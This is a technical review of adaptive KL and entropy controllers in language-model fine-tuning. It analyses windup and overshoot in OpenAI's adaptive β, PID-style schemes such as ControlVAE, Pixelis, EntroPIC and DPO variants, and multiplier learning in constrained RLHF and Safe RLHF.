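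KL has its minimum of zero at the reference model, so it always curves upwards or is flat there. A safety cost may instead change linearly with the policy or curve downwards, in which case it adds no damping or removes some. In this respect the KL constraint is easier to control. But this advantage shrinks as β falls, and windup lowers β just before the damping matters most. Far from the reference model, KL may also curve downwards along some directions in the network's weights.

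Suppose η gives a = 0.01 when β is correct. If training again starts with β at its correct value, the KL is 7.6 nats after 100 updates and β has fallen to 13% of that value. β reaches its minimum at 11%, where the policy closes only about 0.1% of its gap per update. The KL then peaks at about 24 nats around update 210. The overshoot is slightly larger than before and comes much later.

This version is probably closer to how OpenAI's policy moved early in training. Hugging Face notes that the code rescales the advantages in each minibatch to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Lowering β therefore changes the direction of an update more than its size, whereas in the earlier simulation a low β sped up the policy considerably.

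Hugging Face also notes that OpenAI's code reduced the policy's learning rate to zero over the run. As the learning rate falls, the policy responds more slowly to changes in β, so the damping weakens. Near the end, the controller may still be changing β while the policy barely moves, which makes the final β an even less reliable estimate of the correct Lagrange multiplier.

### What real runs show

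There is little direct evidence. Ziegler and colleagues plotted reward over training and reward against KL, but their main text has no plot of KL or β over time. Later reproductions provide some of the missing evidence.

*Regression Report*, a page of training curves, compares OpenAI's original code with an early version of the reproduction over more than 1,500 updates. Its KL axis is marked from 1 to 6 in steps of 1, so the plotted KL probably stayed below 7 nats, against a target of 6. A later *Regression Report* makes the same comparison over about 2,000 updates, and its KL axis is marked at 2, 4 and 6. An overshoot like the simulated one would take the KL to about 13 nats, which would not fit on either axis.

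These curves average several runs, which can hide oscillations that are out of step. But every run starts from a KL of zero at the same time, so averaging should not hide a large first overshoot. The curves are therefore modest evidence against a large overshoot in this setting. The policy may have responded faster than assumed in the model, or the batch size may have made the gain smaller than 0.1.

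It is less certain that the controller was active in all of these runs. The reproduction's project page, vwxyzjn's *lm-human-preference-details*, prints sample responses with their score, KL and total reward. The total is the score minus β times the KL, so each sample reveals the β in use:

β = (score − total)/KL

| Run | β in the positive-sentiment task | β in the descriptive-writing task |
|---|---|---|
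| Starting value | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| OpenAI's code | 0.150 | 0.150 |
| Reproduction | 0.165 | 0.374 |

In the reproduction, β clearly changed, and the two tasks needed quite different values to reach the same target, which supports adapting β. In the samples from OpenAI's code, β equals its starting value in both tasks, to within rounding. An active controller could return to that value by chance, but it is unlikely to do so in both tasks. The three descriptive-writing samples from that code also have an average KL of 11.3 nats, well above the target of 6. The controller may have been inactive in those runs, although three samples are too few to be sure.

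The run in a third *Regression Report*, a short test of the TRL library, looks more like windup. The plots cover about 80 steps, with a β axis from 0.14 to 0.2 and a KL axis marked only up to 3. If β started at 0.2 and the target was 6, the controller was steadily lowering β because the policy had not yet drifted far. A fall to 0.14 would average about 0.45% per update. The run was too short to show whether an overshoot would have followed.

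The clearest KL spikes have a different explanation. When Hugging Face trained GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2 model, the KL reached 17.5 nats in one run, nearly three times the target. Hugging Face attributed the spikes to PyTorch's version of the Adam optimizer, which takes larger steps early in training than the TensorFlow version OpenAI used. In a test that started from the same data, the PyTorch version moved the policy about six times as far in the first two epochs, measured by an approximate KL. A custom optimizer that copied TensorFlow's behaviour matched the original closely, and the spikes with GPT-2 XL were much smaller.

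The controller probably did not start this spike, but it was poorly suited to stopping it. Because of the clip, β rises no faster at a KL of 17.5 nats than at 7.2. Under the inverse-square law, bringing the KL from 17.5 down to 6 requires a β about 1.7 times as large. Raising β that much takes at least 27 updates at 2% each, plus the time the policy takes to respond.

A fluctuating KL is not enough to diagnose controller oscillation, because KL can fluctuate without a controller, as it did in Lambert's run with β at zero. A better sign would be a quarter-cycle lag between KL and β, like the one Stooke and colleagues found between cost and multiplier, which also appears in the simulated run. Checking a real run for this lag requires its KL and β curves, ideally not averaged over seeds.

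### When a temporary excursion matters

In safe reinforcement learning, a constraint violation during training can itself be the harm, as when a robot hits an obstacle. Stooke and colleagues therefore ideally aim to satisfy the cost limit at every iteration. Sohrabi and colleagues, who study constrained training more generally, judge a method by whether it satisfies the constraints at the end of training.

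For most language models, the second standard is closer to what developers need. If a model writes strange text in a closed training environment for 130 updates and then recovers, the excursion may waste only computing time. The developer can also reload an earlier checkpoint, but that would not repair a robot damaged during training.

But the policy may not recover fully. In the earlier example, the reference model answers A or B with equal probability. Suppose an excursion leaves the policy answering A 99.99% of the time. Even if the policy answered this prompt 1,024 times per batch, B would appear in only about one batch in ten. When every response is A, they all have the same reward and KL penalty, so subtracting the average leaves no difference to learn from. Raising β doesn't help in those batches, so B may take a long time to return.

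An overshoot can also affect the reward model. In their summarization experiments, Ziegler and colleagues kept collecting human judgments of the policy's latest responses and retraining the reward model on them. They fixed β there, but with an adaptive controller, responses from an overshoot would enter the reward model's training data and stay there after the KL fell again.

*Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2023) describes a more abrupt failure. Its PPO runs were prone to collapse after 10 to 20 iterations, even with a KL penalty and a change to how the value estimates were trained. A controller that changes β by at most 2% per update could raise it by at most 49% in 20 iterations, which might be too little to prevent such a collapse. The researchers saved a model at every iteration, which lets a developer go back to one from before the collapse.

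The final checkpoint's KL also depends on when training stops. If the simulated run ended at update 100, the saved model would have a KL of 21.8 nats, more than twice the target. The swings have time to die out in a long run, but many fine-tuning runs are short.

Stopping rules can make this problem worse. djdumpling (2025), a blogger, trained GPT-2 to write negative film reviews with a fixed β and ended a run once the KL penalty or the reward had exceeded a threshold for a set number of consecutive gradient steps. A run that stops because of KL therefore ends with a policy that has been over the limit for all of those steps. The code compares the threshold with β times the KL, so halving β doubles the KL it allows. With an adaptive controller, this rule would allow more KL during windup, just when the policy is about to overshoot.

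The comparison with safe reinforcement learning is closest when a model acts in the world while it is still training. In *Pixelis*, Zhou (2026) trained a model to answer questions about images and videos with tools such as zooming and object tracking. The model keeps updating its weights at test time, using agreement among its own attempts in place of correct answers. A penalty keeps the model's KL divergence from a slowly moving average of its past weights between 0.1 and 0.2 nats per token. When Zhou removed the safety control, the KL rose above 0.4 and accuracy collapsed. If this happened in a deployed system, users would receive wrong answers while the KL was too high, and returning to the target later would not correct those answers.

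## PI and PID controllers applied to KL and entropy

In the simulation above, a proportional term removed most of the overshoot, much as PID control had in robotics tasks. Several published systems use proportional, integral or derivative terms to control KL or entropy. The effect of these terms depends on whether the controller sets its coefficient directly or multiplies the old one, and on how the coefficient affects the model during training.

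### ControlVAE

A variational autoencoder (VAE) has two networks. The encoder turns an input, such as an image, into a probability distribution over short numerical codes. The decoder tries to rebuild the input from a code drawn from that distribution. Training maximizes

log-likelihood of the reconstruction − β KL(code distribution ‖ prior)

The prior is a fixed normal distribution, so this KL measures roughly how much information the code carries about the input, rather than drift from an earlier model. If it falls to zero, every input has the same code distribution and the decoder learns to ignore the codes, so a developer may want to raise the KL.

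With the error written as e = KL − d, *ControlVAE* sets β to

β_t = K_P/(1 + exp(−e_t)) + K_I (e_1 + … + e_t) + β_min

For images and text, K_P is 0.01, K_I is 0.0001, and β stays between 0 and 1. There is no derivative term, because it would respond mostly to noise in the KL.

This rule sets β afresh at each step, so its first term is a true proportional term that depends only on the present error. That term can add at most 0.01 to β, and at an error of 10 nats the integral term moves β that far in ten steps. The proportional term matters more near the target, where an error of 1 nat changes it by as much as the integral term would change in 23 steps.

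The plain multiplier method is this rule with K_P set to zero, and *ControlVAE* treats it as a special case of its controller. The integral term then equals a multiplier that starts at zero. Because the constraint is the equality KL = d, the controller raises KL when it is below d and lowers it when it is above. In the image experiments, the controller had to raise KL, because an ordinary VAE with β fixed at 1 reached 118 nats on CIFAR-10 and 127 on CelebA, below the targets of 145 and 155.

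The table compares the methods over five seeds. The evidence lower bound (ELBO) is the training objective with β = 1, and higher is better. FID measures how far generated images are from real ones, and lower is better.

| Dataset | Method | ELBO | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary VAE | −372.10 ± 0.64 | 135.25 ± 0.31 |
| CIFAR-10 | Plain multiplier | −366.87 ± 0.90 | 124.76 ± 0.58 |
| CIFAR-10 | ControlVAE | −365.18 ± 0.37 | 122.36 ± 0.33 |
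| CelebA | Ordinary VAE | −472.21 ± 0.52 | 89.33 ± 0.51 |
| CelebA | Plain multiplier | −469.09 ± 0.85 | 87.01 ± 0.37 |
| CelebA | ControlVAE | −468.93 ± 0.71 | 86.91 ± 0.49 |

Most of the improvement over the ordinary VAE comes from the higher KL target, since the plain multiplier method gets most of it too. On CelebA, the difference between the two controllers is smaller than the variation between seeds.

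*ControlVAE* also reports that the plain multiplier method missed its target of 145 nats by a lasting margin, while the PI controller held it. This is odd, because the multiplier method is a form of integral control, which should remove a lasting error. The multiplier may have changed too slowly to reach the correct value before training ended, or it may have been stuck at a bound. The correct β may also have kept changing as the networks improved. If it rises by r per step, an integral controller has a steady error of r/K_I, with or without a proportional term. These explanations all concern the step size or the bounds, so the comparison is weak evidence that the proportional term helps.

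The controller is also meant to prevent windup by freezing the integral when β goes out of range. However, the printed pseudocode clips β to its permitted range at the end of every step, and the next step tests the clipped value. After the first step the test always passes, so the integral never freezes. Suppose a text model has a target of 3 nats and its KL stays at zero for 1,000 steps. The integral falls to −0.3, and the KL must then stay 1 nat above the target for about 3,000 steps before β can rise above zero. The fault may exist only in the printed version. Ordinary dual ascent with a floor at zero avoids this problem because the floor applies to the accumulated value.

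*ControlVAE* bases its choice of target KL on a theorem that, under a smoothness assumption on the decoder, bounds how much reconstruction can improve when the KL rises. For an ordinary VAE with a KL of 118 nats, the theorem implies that a target above about 151 nats cannot improve the ELBO. The paper concludes that any smaller increase will improve it, but this does not follow, because an upper bound on the benefit does not show that there is one. The experiments are better evidence for the chosen targets than the proof is.

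### Pixelis

Pixelis, the model for questions about images and videos that Zhou trained, has a target KL of 0.15 nats per token and a permitted range of 0.10 to 0.20. During fine-tuning, the controller measures KL from a frozen model. At test time, it measures KL from the moving average of the policy's own past weights. In both stages, each update multiplies β by 1 + u_t, where

u_t = 0.30 e_t + 0.05 I_t + 0.10 Δe_t

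I_t is the running sum of errors, and Δe_t is the change in the error since the last update. The three numbers are the gains K_P, K_I and K_D. The code smooths the KL before computing the error, and it keeps I_t between −5 and 5 and β between 0.001 and 100.

Zhou calls this a PID controller, and u does contain the three standard terms. But 1 + u multiplies the old β, so each term changes β instead of setting it. Taking logarithms, and treating the terms as small, gives

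log β_T ≈ log β_0 + K_P (sum of e_t) + K_I (sum of I_t) + K_D (latest error − initial error)

The "proportional" term adds up past errors, so it is integral control of log β, like OpenAI's rule. The "integral" term adds up a quantity that is already a sum, so it integrates twice. The "derivative" term adds up successive changes in the error, which sum to the last error minus the first, so it acts proportionally. Deleting the "integral" term would leave a true PI controller on log β, with an integral gain of 0.30 and a proportional gain of 0.10. That is very little proportional action compared with the simulation of OpenAI's rule, where the proportional gain that removed most of the overshoot was 40 times the integral gain.

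If the KL stays at 0.20, the error is a constant 0.05. The first term then raises β by 1.5% at every update. The second adds 0.25% at the first update, 0.5% at the next, and 1.5% at the sixth, where it equals the first term, and exceeds it after that. The two terms are equal at the sixth update for any constant error, because the first gain is six times the second.

Double integration makes overshoot hard to avoid. β settles only when both the error and I, the sum of all past errors, are zero. The policy starts with a KL of zero, below the target, so I becomes negative and can return to zero only if the KL later rises above the target. If the error stays at its initial value of −0.15, I reaches its limit of −5 after 34 updates. At that point β falls by 25% per update even if the KL is exactly on target. If the KL then stays 10% above the target, I takes 333 updates to return to zero. The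 limit on I is supposed to prevent windup, but it is too loose for errors this small.

The smoothing makes this worse. If the previous smoothed value has a weight of 0.9 in each update, the smoothed KL lags the true KL by about nine updates. The first term compensates for only about six updates of lag, which is the ratio of K_P to K_I. In the two-variable model used for OpenAI's controller, Zhou's gains and smoothing produce oscillations that grow until they reach one of the limits, whatever the response speed.

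Zhou nevertheless reports choosing the gains so that overshoot stayed below 10% and the KL reached its target within 200 steps. A 10% overshoot would take the KL to 0.165. The published test-time figures come from runs of 8,000 steps:

| Test-time method | Median KL | 95th percentile of KL | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted voting, with abstention | 0.16 | 0.19 | +3.5 |
| Simple majority voting | 0.22 | 0.29 | +1.8 |
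| A method without tools | 0.23 | 0.35 | +1.5 |

The first row is the full Pixelis method. Its 95th percentile KL is 27% above the target, so the KL exceeded a 10% margin at least some of the time. When Zhou flipped 30% of the votes, the 95th percentile rose to 0.21, just outside the permitted range. The 10% figure could still be right for the first approach to the target or for the smoothed KL, but these results don't test either case.

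The results also do not show what the integral and derivative terms contribute. Zhou writes that PID control settles faster and overshoots less than a purely proportional update, but the KL tables compare voting methods, not controllers. KL exceeded 0.4 when the safety control was removed, which shows that some control is needed. However, the majority voting results suggest that much of the reduction in KL comes from something other than the controller. Zhou states that the comparisons use the same KL range, so if majority voting ran with the same controller, its median KL was still 47% above target. Weighted voting with abstention skips updates when the model's attempts disagree, which may keep KL down before the controller has to act.

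The Pixelis KL fluctuates much less than it would under the printed rule in the two-variable model. A real policy may respond differently from this model, especially at test time, when the average used for comparison moves towards the policy. The code may also differ from the printed equation.

### EntroPIC

Entropy measures how uncertain a policy is about its next token. It is zero when the policy is certain, 0.69 nats for an even choice between two tokens, and about 0.1 nats when one of two tokens has a probability of 98%. Reinforcement learning tends to lower entropy. A policy that becomes too certain too early stops trying alternatives, and its learning stalls.

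Yang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *EntroPIC*, control entropy by changing how much the policy learns from good and bad responses. Reinforcing good responses tends to concentrate probability on what the policy already does, which lowers entropy. Penalizing bad ones tends to spread probability out. EntroPIC multiplies the weight of good samples by 1 + α and that of bad samples by 1 − α, with

α_t = K_P e_t + K_I (e_1 + … + e_{t−1})

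where e is the entropy minus its target. The default gains are K_P = 1 and K_I = 0.01. Since the rule sets α directly, its terms do what their names say.

The final version changes the weights only for tokens with a probability above 95%. Yang and colleagues give practical reasons for this, such as leaving rare tokens free for exploration. This restriction also makes the direction of control more reliable, because the effect of reinforcing a token depends on its probability. *Flexible Entropy Control in RLVR from a Gradient-Preserving Perspective* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2026) shows that reinforcing a token usually lowers entropy if the token was likely, but raises it if the token was unlikely.

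To see when proportional control is enough, let C be the effect of α on entropy at each step, and D the change in entropy that training would cause at the target with α at zero. Near the target,

e_{t+1} = e_t − C α_t + D

If D is zero, proportional control multiplies the error by 1 − C K_P at each step, and the error decays to zero. Here α determines how fast entropy changes, so the entropy itself accumulates the corrections, whereas β in the KL penalty determines the level at which the KL eventually settles. If D is not zero, α must remain nonzero to cancel it, and a proportional controller can hold α at the required value only if an error of D/(C K_P) remains. An integral term can supply that value from past errors while the current error is zero.

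Suppose training keeps lowering entropy, and stopping this requires an α of −0.05. With K_P = 1 and no integral term, entropy settles 0.05 nats below its target. For the 0.1-nat target used in the experiments, entropy would settle at half the target. Adding an integral term with K_I = 0.01 removes the error once the past errors add up to −5, because the integral term then supplies the full −0.05.

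Yang and colleagues conclude that proportional control suffices for on-policy training, where the current policy writes every response it learns from, but that off-policy training, which reuses responses from a slightly older policy, needs the integral term. Their off-policy proof includes a quantity D, which comes from the mismatch between the two policies. Their on-policy proof sets D to zero by assuming that entropy would stay at the target if α were zero. But in their baseline without entropy control, entropy kept falling in on-policy training too, which contradicts that assumption. The integral term is therefore probably needed in both settings, and the default controller includes it.

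The main experiments trained Qwen3-8B-Base on mathematics after supervised fine-tuning, with GRPO as the baseline. The next table gives averages over six benchmarks. The last column counts a problem as solved if any of several attempts was correct.

| Training | Method | Average accuracy | Solved in any attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Initial model | 45.5% | 68.3% |
| On-policy | GRPO | 55.2% | 73.2% |
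| On-policy | AEC, a rival entropy method | 56.9% | 75.2% |
| On-policy | EntroPIC | 58.7% | 77.0% |
| Off-policy | GRPO | 49.3% | 69.4% |
| Off-policy | EntroPIC, proportional only | 52.2% | 72.2% |
| Off-policy | EntroPIC, with integral term | 54.7% | 73.2% |

In off-policy training, only the full controller kept entropy near its target, as the analysis predicts. This is the cleanest test of an integral term among the systems here, because the two versions differ in little besides that term. The accuracy figures are less certain, since the table doesn't report variation between training runs. AEC kept entropy above the target rather than at it, but still achieved about half of EntroPIC's gain over GRPO. Preventing entropy collapse may therefore account for some of the benefit, and the exact entropy level may matter less.

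Holding entropy steady may not be the best aim. One schedule that Chen, Shi and colleagues propose deliberately makes entropy oscillate. Training lowers it to 20% of its initial value, then raises it past an upper threshold, and repeats. The upper threshold falls steadily over the run, so the oscillations shrink. This is on-off control with a gap between the two switching points, and it needs no gains.

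### DualLoop-DPO and ε-DPO

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a policy on stored pairs of responses, one preferred and one rejected, without a reward model or new samples. It starts from the formula for the best policy at a given β. Solving that formula for the reward shows that the difference in reward between two responses to the same prompt is βM, where

M = log[π(preferred)/π_ref(preferred)] − log[π(rejected)/π_ref(rejected)]

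M is the margin by which the policy has moved towards the preferred response. The DPO loss for a pair is −log σ(βM), where σ(u) = 1/(1 + exp(−u)). Its gradient pushes M upwards with strength βσ(−βM).

In this loss β has two effects, which pull in opposite directions. If people prefer one response in 80% of comparisons, the loss is lowest when βM = log 4. The final margin is then 13.9 nats at β = 0.1 and 6.9 nats at β = 0.2, so a higher β means less drift, as with an ordinary KL penalty. But at the start of training M is zero and the push is β/2, so doubling β doubles it. For a single labelled pair, raising β strengthens the push as long as βM is below about 1.28. At β = 0.1, that covers every margin below 12.8 nats. (Adam's rescaling of gradients would weaken this second effect.)

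Chai (2026), in *Adaptive KL Control for Direct Preference Optimization in Instruction-Following LLMs*, combines two loops in a method called DualLoop-DPO. The fast loop raises β on batches where the policy is uncertain:

β_total = β_base (1 + 4H)

where H is a measure of the batch's entropy. This uses β as a volume control on learning. The slow loop adjusts the base value from a smoothed KL:

β_base ← β_base exp(0.01 (KL − d)/d)

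This has exactly the form of multiplicative dual ascent, with a target of 0.04 nats. It makes sense if β determines where the policy ends up. Early in training, though, raising β when the KL is too high makes the policy move faster and pushes the KL further from its target. Chai motivates the method by arguing that a high β amplifies updates and causes excessive drift, which makes the slow loop's direction hard to justify.

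The slow loop also has little time to act, since training lasted 120 steps. If the KL were 20% above target throughout, β_base would rise by 27%, whereas the fast loop multiplies β by five on a batch with H = 1. Chai does not state whether the target is per token or per response and reports no KL measurements, so it is unclear whether the KL came close to 0.04 nats.

Chai trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on about 300 preference pairs with one seed, and two language models judged the responses. DualLoop-DPO won 86.3% of comparisons against training with a fixed β and 87.0% against the untrained model. These results are hard to reconcile with an earlier test on 50 prompts, where the best fixed β beat the untrained model 92% of the time according to one judge and 84% according to the other, about as often as DualLoop-DPO did. Two methods that beat a common opponent equally often would not usually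 be so far apart when compared directly. Without the slow loop's smoothing, the win rate fell from 86% to 78%, and without the fast loop it fell to 80%. On a set of safety prompts, the judges preferred DualLoop-DPO to the untrained model only 30.5% of the time, so the controller did not preserve the model's safety behaviour.

ε-DPO goes further in treating β as a learning weight. Lee, Han and colleagues (2025), in *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization*, choose a separate β for each pair. They estimate how strongly the policy would favour the preferred response if training had used a slightly lower or higher β. If a lower β would separate the two responses better, the pair gets β/(1 + ε). If a higher one would, it gets β/(1 − ε). Otherwise β stays the same. The average over the batch becomes the starting value for the next step.

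The estimate needs no extra training, because the formula for the best policy shows how to move from one β to another. Dividing β by 1 + ε multiplies every log ratio to the reference model by 1 + ε, apart from a constant that cancels within a pair, so the margin M becomes (1 + ε)M. If this held exactly, the test would depend only on the sign of M. ε-DPO would lower β on pairs where the policy had already moved towards the preferred response, and raise it where the policy had moved away. In practice, ε-DPO applies the adjustment token by token, which is only approximate, but its behaviour still fits this account. Lee and colleagues found smaller average margins on the pairs where it raises β.

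The rule uses neither a KL target nor the measured KL. Suppose ε is 0.01 and each batch lowers β on 70% of pairs and raises it on the rest. β then falls by about 0.4% per step, to 14% of its starting value after 500 steps, and the rule has no mechanism to raise it if the policy drifts too far. Lee and colleagues did find that a larger ε made the KL rise faster.

With the 8-billion-parameter Llama-3-Instruct, ε-DPO had a length-adjusted win rate of 46.4% on the chatbot benchmark AlpacaEval 2, compared with 40.3% for ordinary DPO. Lee and colleagues took the DPO figure from another team's report. A better test of KL control used a smaller Gemma model and four starting values of β. In that test, ε-DPO's best win rate was higher than DPO's, and at a given KL it did better than a method that periodically updates the reference model. ε-DPO may therefore improve the model more for a given amount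 of drift, even though it doesn't limit drift.

### Which of these solve a constrained problem

Suppose the quantity a controller measures has settled at its target and the policy has stopped changing. If the training objective is the reward minus β times that same quantity, the policy satisfies the first-order conditions for maximizing reward with the quantity fixed at the target, and β is the Lagrange multiplier. The proportional and derivative terms affect how training reaches this point, but not these conditions.

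*ControlVAE* meets this test, with reconstruction in place of reward, as long as β is not stuck at a bound. It is also the only one of these papers that states the constrained problem and derives the integral term from it. Pixelis meets the test during fine-tuning, when its reference model is frozen, provided its controller settles. Its supplement states the constraint as a KL of at most 0.20, but the controller targets a KL of 0.15 and lowers β whenever the KL is below that, so it solves the problem with an equality constraint.

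DualLoop-DPO could meet this condition in principle. Fully trained DPO produces the best policy for its β under the reward implied by the preferences, so a slow enough outer loop could find the β that gives a chosen KL. In practice, the fast loop changes β from batch to batch, and 120 steps are unlikely to bring the policy close to its optimum. ε-DPO sets no KL limit, so its β is not the multiplier on one, although Lee and colleagues cite the multiplier interpretation as motivation.

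EntroPIC only regulates measured entropy. Its α changes the weight of samples rather than multiplying the entropy gradient, so a policy at the target entropy does not necessarily have the highest reward possible at that entropy. Entropy is also a poor measure of drift from the reference model. If the reference model gives two tokens probabilities of 98% and 2%, and the policy swaps them, entropy is unchanged but the KL is 3.7 nats.

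At test time, Pixelis does regulate a KL, but it measures this KL between the policy and a moving average of the policy's weights, so the limit moves with the policy. The average keeps 99% of its previous value at each update, so it trails a steadily moving policy by about 99 updates. In the normal-distribution example, a policy that moves steadily in one direction and stays 0.15 nats from such an average is nearly 1,000 nats from its starting point after 8,000 updates.

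## Constrained RLHF with learned multipliers

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on a reward learned from people's judgments. Some RLHF methods start from a constrained problem and learn its multipliers by dual ascent, but most of these constrain a reward or a harm score, not the KL.

### Exchanging the objective and the constraint

Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, put the limit on the reward. Increasing a learned reward beyond a certain score makes the responses worse. They call that score the proxy point and train the policy to reach but not pass it.

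Moskovitz and colleagues trained GPT-2 to write the next line of everyday conversations, using two rewards. One, METEOR, measures how closely the wording matches the line a person wrote, and the other measures whether the response has the same intent as that line, such as asking a question. An average of six other measures of wording and diversity stood in for human ratings. They chose this average because it falls when training pushes either reward too far, not because it models human preferences.

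To find the proxy points, they trained five seeds on each reward alone, without a KL penalty, and watched the evaluation score rise and then fall. The two rewards are correlated, so the best value of one depends on the other. They therefore fitted a surface to the evaluation score as a function of both rewards and took its highest point, at 0.23 for METEOR and 0.48 for intent. They then used these values as thresholds in three constrained methods:

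| Method | Objective | Constraint on each reward |
|---|---|---|
| μ-PPO | Minimize KL from the reference model | At least the threshold |
| ξ-PPO | Minimize KL from the reference model | Equal to the threshold |
| All-PPO | Maximize a weighted sum of the rewards | At most the threshold |

The baseline was PPO with fixed reward weights and OpenAI's adaptive KL coefficient, which Moskovitz and colleagues also identify as a Lagrange multiplier.

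μ-PPO and ξ-PPO exchange the roles of reward and KL. With one reward and a threshold θ, the Lagrangian is

−KL(π ‖ π_ref) + λ (E[r] − θ)

Dividing the Lagrangian by λ gives E[r] − KL/λ, apart from a constant, which is the usual penalized objective with β = 1/λ. Both problems therefore have the same family of optimal policies. In the normal example, an average reward of 4.47 corresponds to a KL of 10 nats, whichever of the two the developer fixes.

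The two versions behave differently when the developer misjudges the reward's standard deviation. If it is 2 instead of 1, a reward threshold of 4.47 requires only 2.5 nats of KL, and if it is 0.5, the same threshold requires 40 nats. A limit on KL would hold drift at 10 nats in both cases and let the reward vary.

If the policy cannot reach a KL target, the KL stays below it, but if the policy cannot reach a reward threshold, λ keeps rising and the KL matters less and less. Moskovitz and colleagues saw something similar when they raised the thresholds by 10%. Training pushed the rewards past the point where they were useful, regardless of the KL.

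KL can temporarily overshoot even when it is the objective being minimized. Suppose λ starts at zero and rises by 0.1 per update for each unit of missing reward, while the policy closes 1% of the gap to its optimum at each update. λ grows too large while the reward is still below its threshold, and the KL peaks at about 27 nats around update 100, although meeting the threshold requires only 10. With a gain of 0.01 instead of 0.1, the KL peaks at 13.6 nats around update 360.

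### Bounding the multipliers

Moskovitz and colleagues found that noise and the changing policy could make the multiplier updates unstable, so they bounded the multipliers. For the inequality constraints, each multiplier is σ(u), where u is an unbounded number that training adjusts and σ is the sigmoid function, which maps it to between 0 and 1. With N rewards, the policy then trains on the combined advantage

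(N − Σ σ(u_i)) A_KL + Σ σ(u_i) A_i

where A_KL is the advantage for staying close to the reference model and A_i is the advantage for reward i. When every multiplier is near 1, the KL has almost no weight. For equality constraints, they replaced the sigmoid with tanh, which ranges from −1 to 1. A negative multiplier lowers a reward that has passed its threshold.

With a single reward and a sigmoid, the ratio of the reward's weight to the KL's is exp(u), so adding to u multiplies this ratio, much as OpenAI's rule multiplies β. But the gradient for u also includes the slope of the sigmoid, which is 25 times smaller at a multiplier of 0.99 than at 0.5. A multiplier near its bound therefore changes slowly, even when satisfying the constraint requires a large change.

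Momentum makes this worse. Moskovitz and colleagues used a momentum of 0.1 because larger values kept the multipliers high for too long after the policy had met its constraints. This fits Sohrabi and colleagues' finding that momentum acts as a negative proportional gain.

Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, encountered the slow response when they reimplemented ξ-PPO with a learned reward model. Their large batches left few training steps, and tanh slowed the multiplier's updates so much that it stayed high long after the policy had met the constraint. They replaced tanh with clipping between −1 and 1.

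The slope of tanh is 1 minus its square, so a multiplier near 1 changes slowly. For a constant error and small steps, bringing it from 0.99 to zero takes about 26 times as many updates with tanh as with clipping. Clipping the stored value also limits windup.

The change did not make the method fully stable. Dai, Chen and colleagues call it the most unstable of the methods they compared, because response lengths varied unpredictably during training. An oscillating multiplier could cause this variation, but the variation is only indirect evidence of oscillation.

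### Better scores and a hidden oscillation

In the original experiments, μ-PPO and ξ-PPO had the highest evaluation scores, with ξ-PPO slightly ahead at the end. ξ-PPO roughly met both thresholds, while μ-PPO exceeded the intent threshold, as its constraint allows. When Moskovitz and colleagues trained for three times as long, ξ-PPO's score held up better than ordinary PPO's. Lowering the thresholds by 10% made the score rise sooner but level off at a lower value.

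The comparison was fair in its tuning budget: PPO got ten runs to tune its reward weights, the same number that the constrained methods used to find their thresholds. But it does not show that swapping the objective and the constraint helps in itself, because a KL limit with the right target and reward weights has the same best policy. The constrained methods' advantage probably comes from choosing a good stopping point or from adjusting the weights during training.

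They also tried searching for the thresholds during a single run. A hill-climbing method proposed a pair of thresholds, ξ-PPO trained towards that pair, and the method used the evaluation score to choose the next one. This took 256,000 training steps, compared with about 1.4 million for ten preliminary runs and a final one, and still scored well. They caution that few threshold pairs were achievable, so the search may have started near a good one.

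All-PPO did worse than the other two constrained methods, which Moskovitz and colleagues attribute to instability. In one run they plot, both multipliers and both rewards swing widely throughout training. They warn that averaging over seeds can hide such swings, and that thresholds in the middle of a reward's range make the swings worse.

The choice of objective probably contributes. All-PPO maximizes the same rewards that its constraints cap, so near a cap the objective and the constraint penalty cancel, leaving little curvature to damp the motion. In μ-PPO and ξ-PPO, the curvature of the KL objective provides some damping.

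### Safe RLHF

In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) constrain harm. Crowdworkers ranked responses separately for helpfulness and harmlessness and labelled each one as harmful or harmless. A reward model learned to score helpfulness, and a cost model learned to score harmful responses above zero and harmless ones below it.

Ideally, every response would have a cost below zero. Reinforcement learning cannot easily guarantee this, so the constraint limits the average cost instead. The limit was 0 in the first of three training rounds and −3 in the other two.

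If J is the average cost minus the limit, the multiplier update is

log λ ← log λ + α λ J

The extra λ on the right comes from taking the gradient with respect to log λ. For small steps, the update subtracts αJ from 1/λ, so it is integral control of 1/λ. As a result, the multiplier changes slowly when it is small and quickly when it is large.

Suppose α is 0.04, as in the later rounds, and the cost stays 1 above the limit. Raising λ from 0.1 to 1 takes about 225 updates, compared with 58 without the extra λ. Starting from 1, however, λ passes 10 after 24 updates and 100 after 27. In practice the cost should fall before then, and the researchers limit the size of updates by dividing the policy's objective by 1 + λ, as Stooke and colleagues did.

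Dai, Pan and colleagues estimate the average cost with a moving average of the cost model's scores. The averaging reduces noise but adds delay, like the smoothing in Pixelis.

They also split the KL penalty in two. Half of it lowers the reward and the other half raises the cost, so the policy maximizes

[r − (β/2) KL − λ (c + (β/2) KL)] / (1 + λ) = (r − λc)/(1 + λ) − (β/2) KL

The KL term therefore has the same weight in the final objective for every value of λ. With β fixed at 0.1, that weight is 0.05. However, the amount of reward needed to offset one nat of KL is 0.05(1 + λ), which rises from 0.1 at λ = 1 to 0.55 at λ = 10.

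The published training curves show λ and the smoothed cost during the first round. Dai, Pan and colleagues say that λ is smaller once the policy meets the limit, as one would expect from dual ascent. They do not report how often or how far the cost exceeded the limit, and a moving average can hide short violations. The curves therefore cannot be compared with the violation rates from robotics.

Crowdworkers judged 53.08% of the original Alpaca-7B model's responses to the evaluation prompts to be harmful, compared with 2.45% after three rounds. This drop cannot be attributed to the multiplier alone, because the researchers also collected new attack prompts and trained new cost models between rounds.

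In a more direct comparison with seven fixed weights on the cost, from 0.01 to 100, Safe RLHF gave a better combination of helpfulness and harmlessness than any of them in GPT-4's evaluations. In theory, a fixed weight equal to the final λ should give the same best policy, because a positive KL coefficient makes the best policy unique for each λ. The difference may come from the path of training or from gaps between the weights tested.

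### A fixed penalty in place of a multiplier

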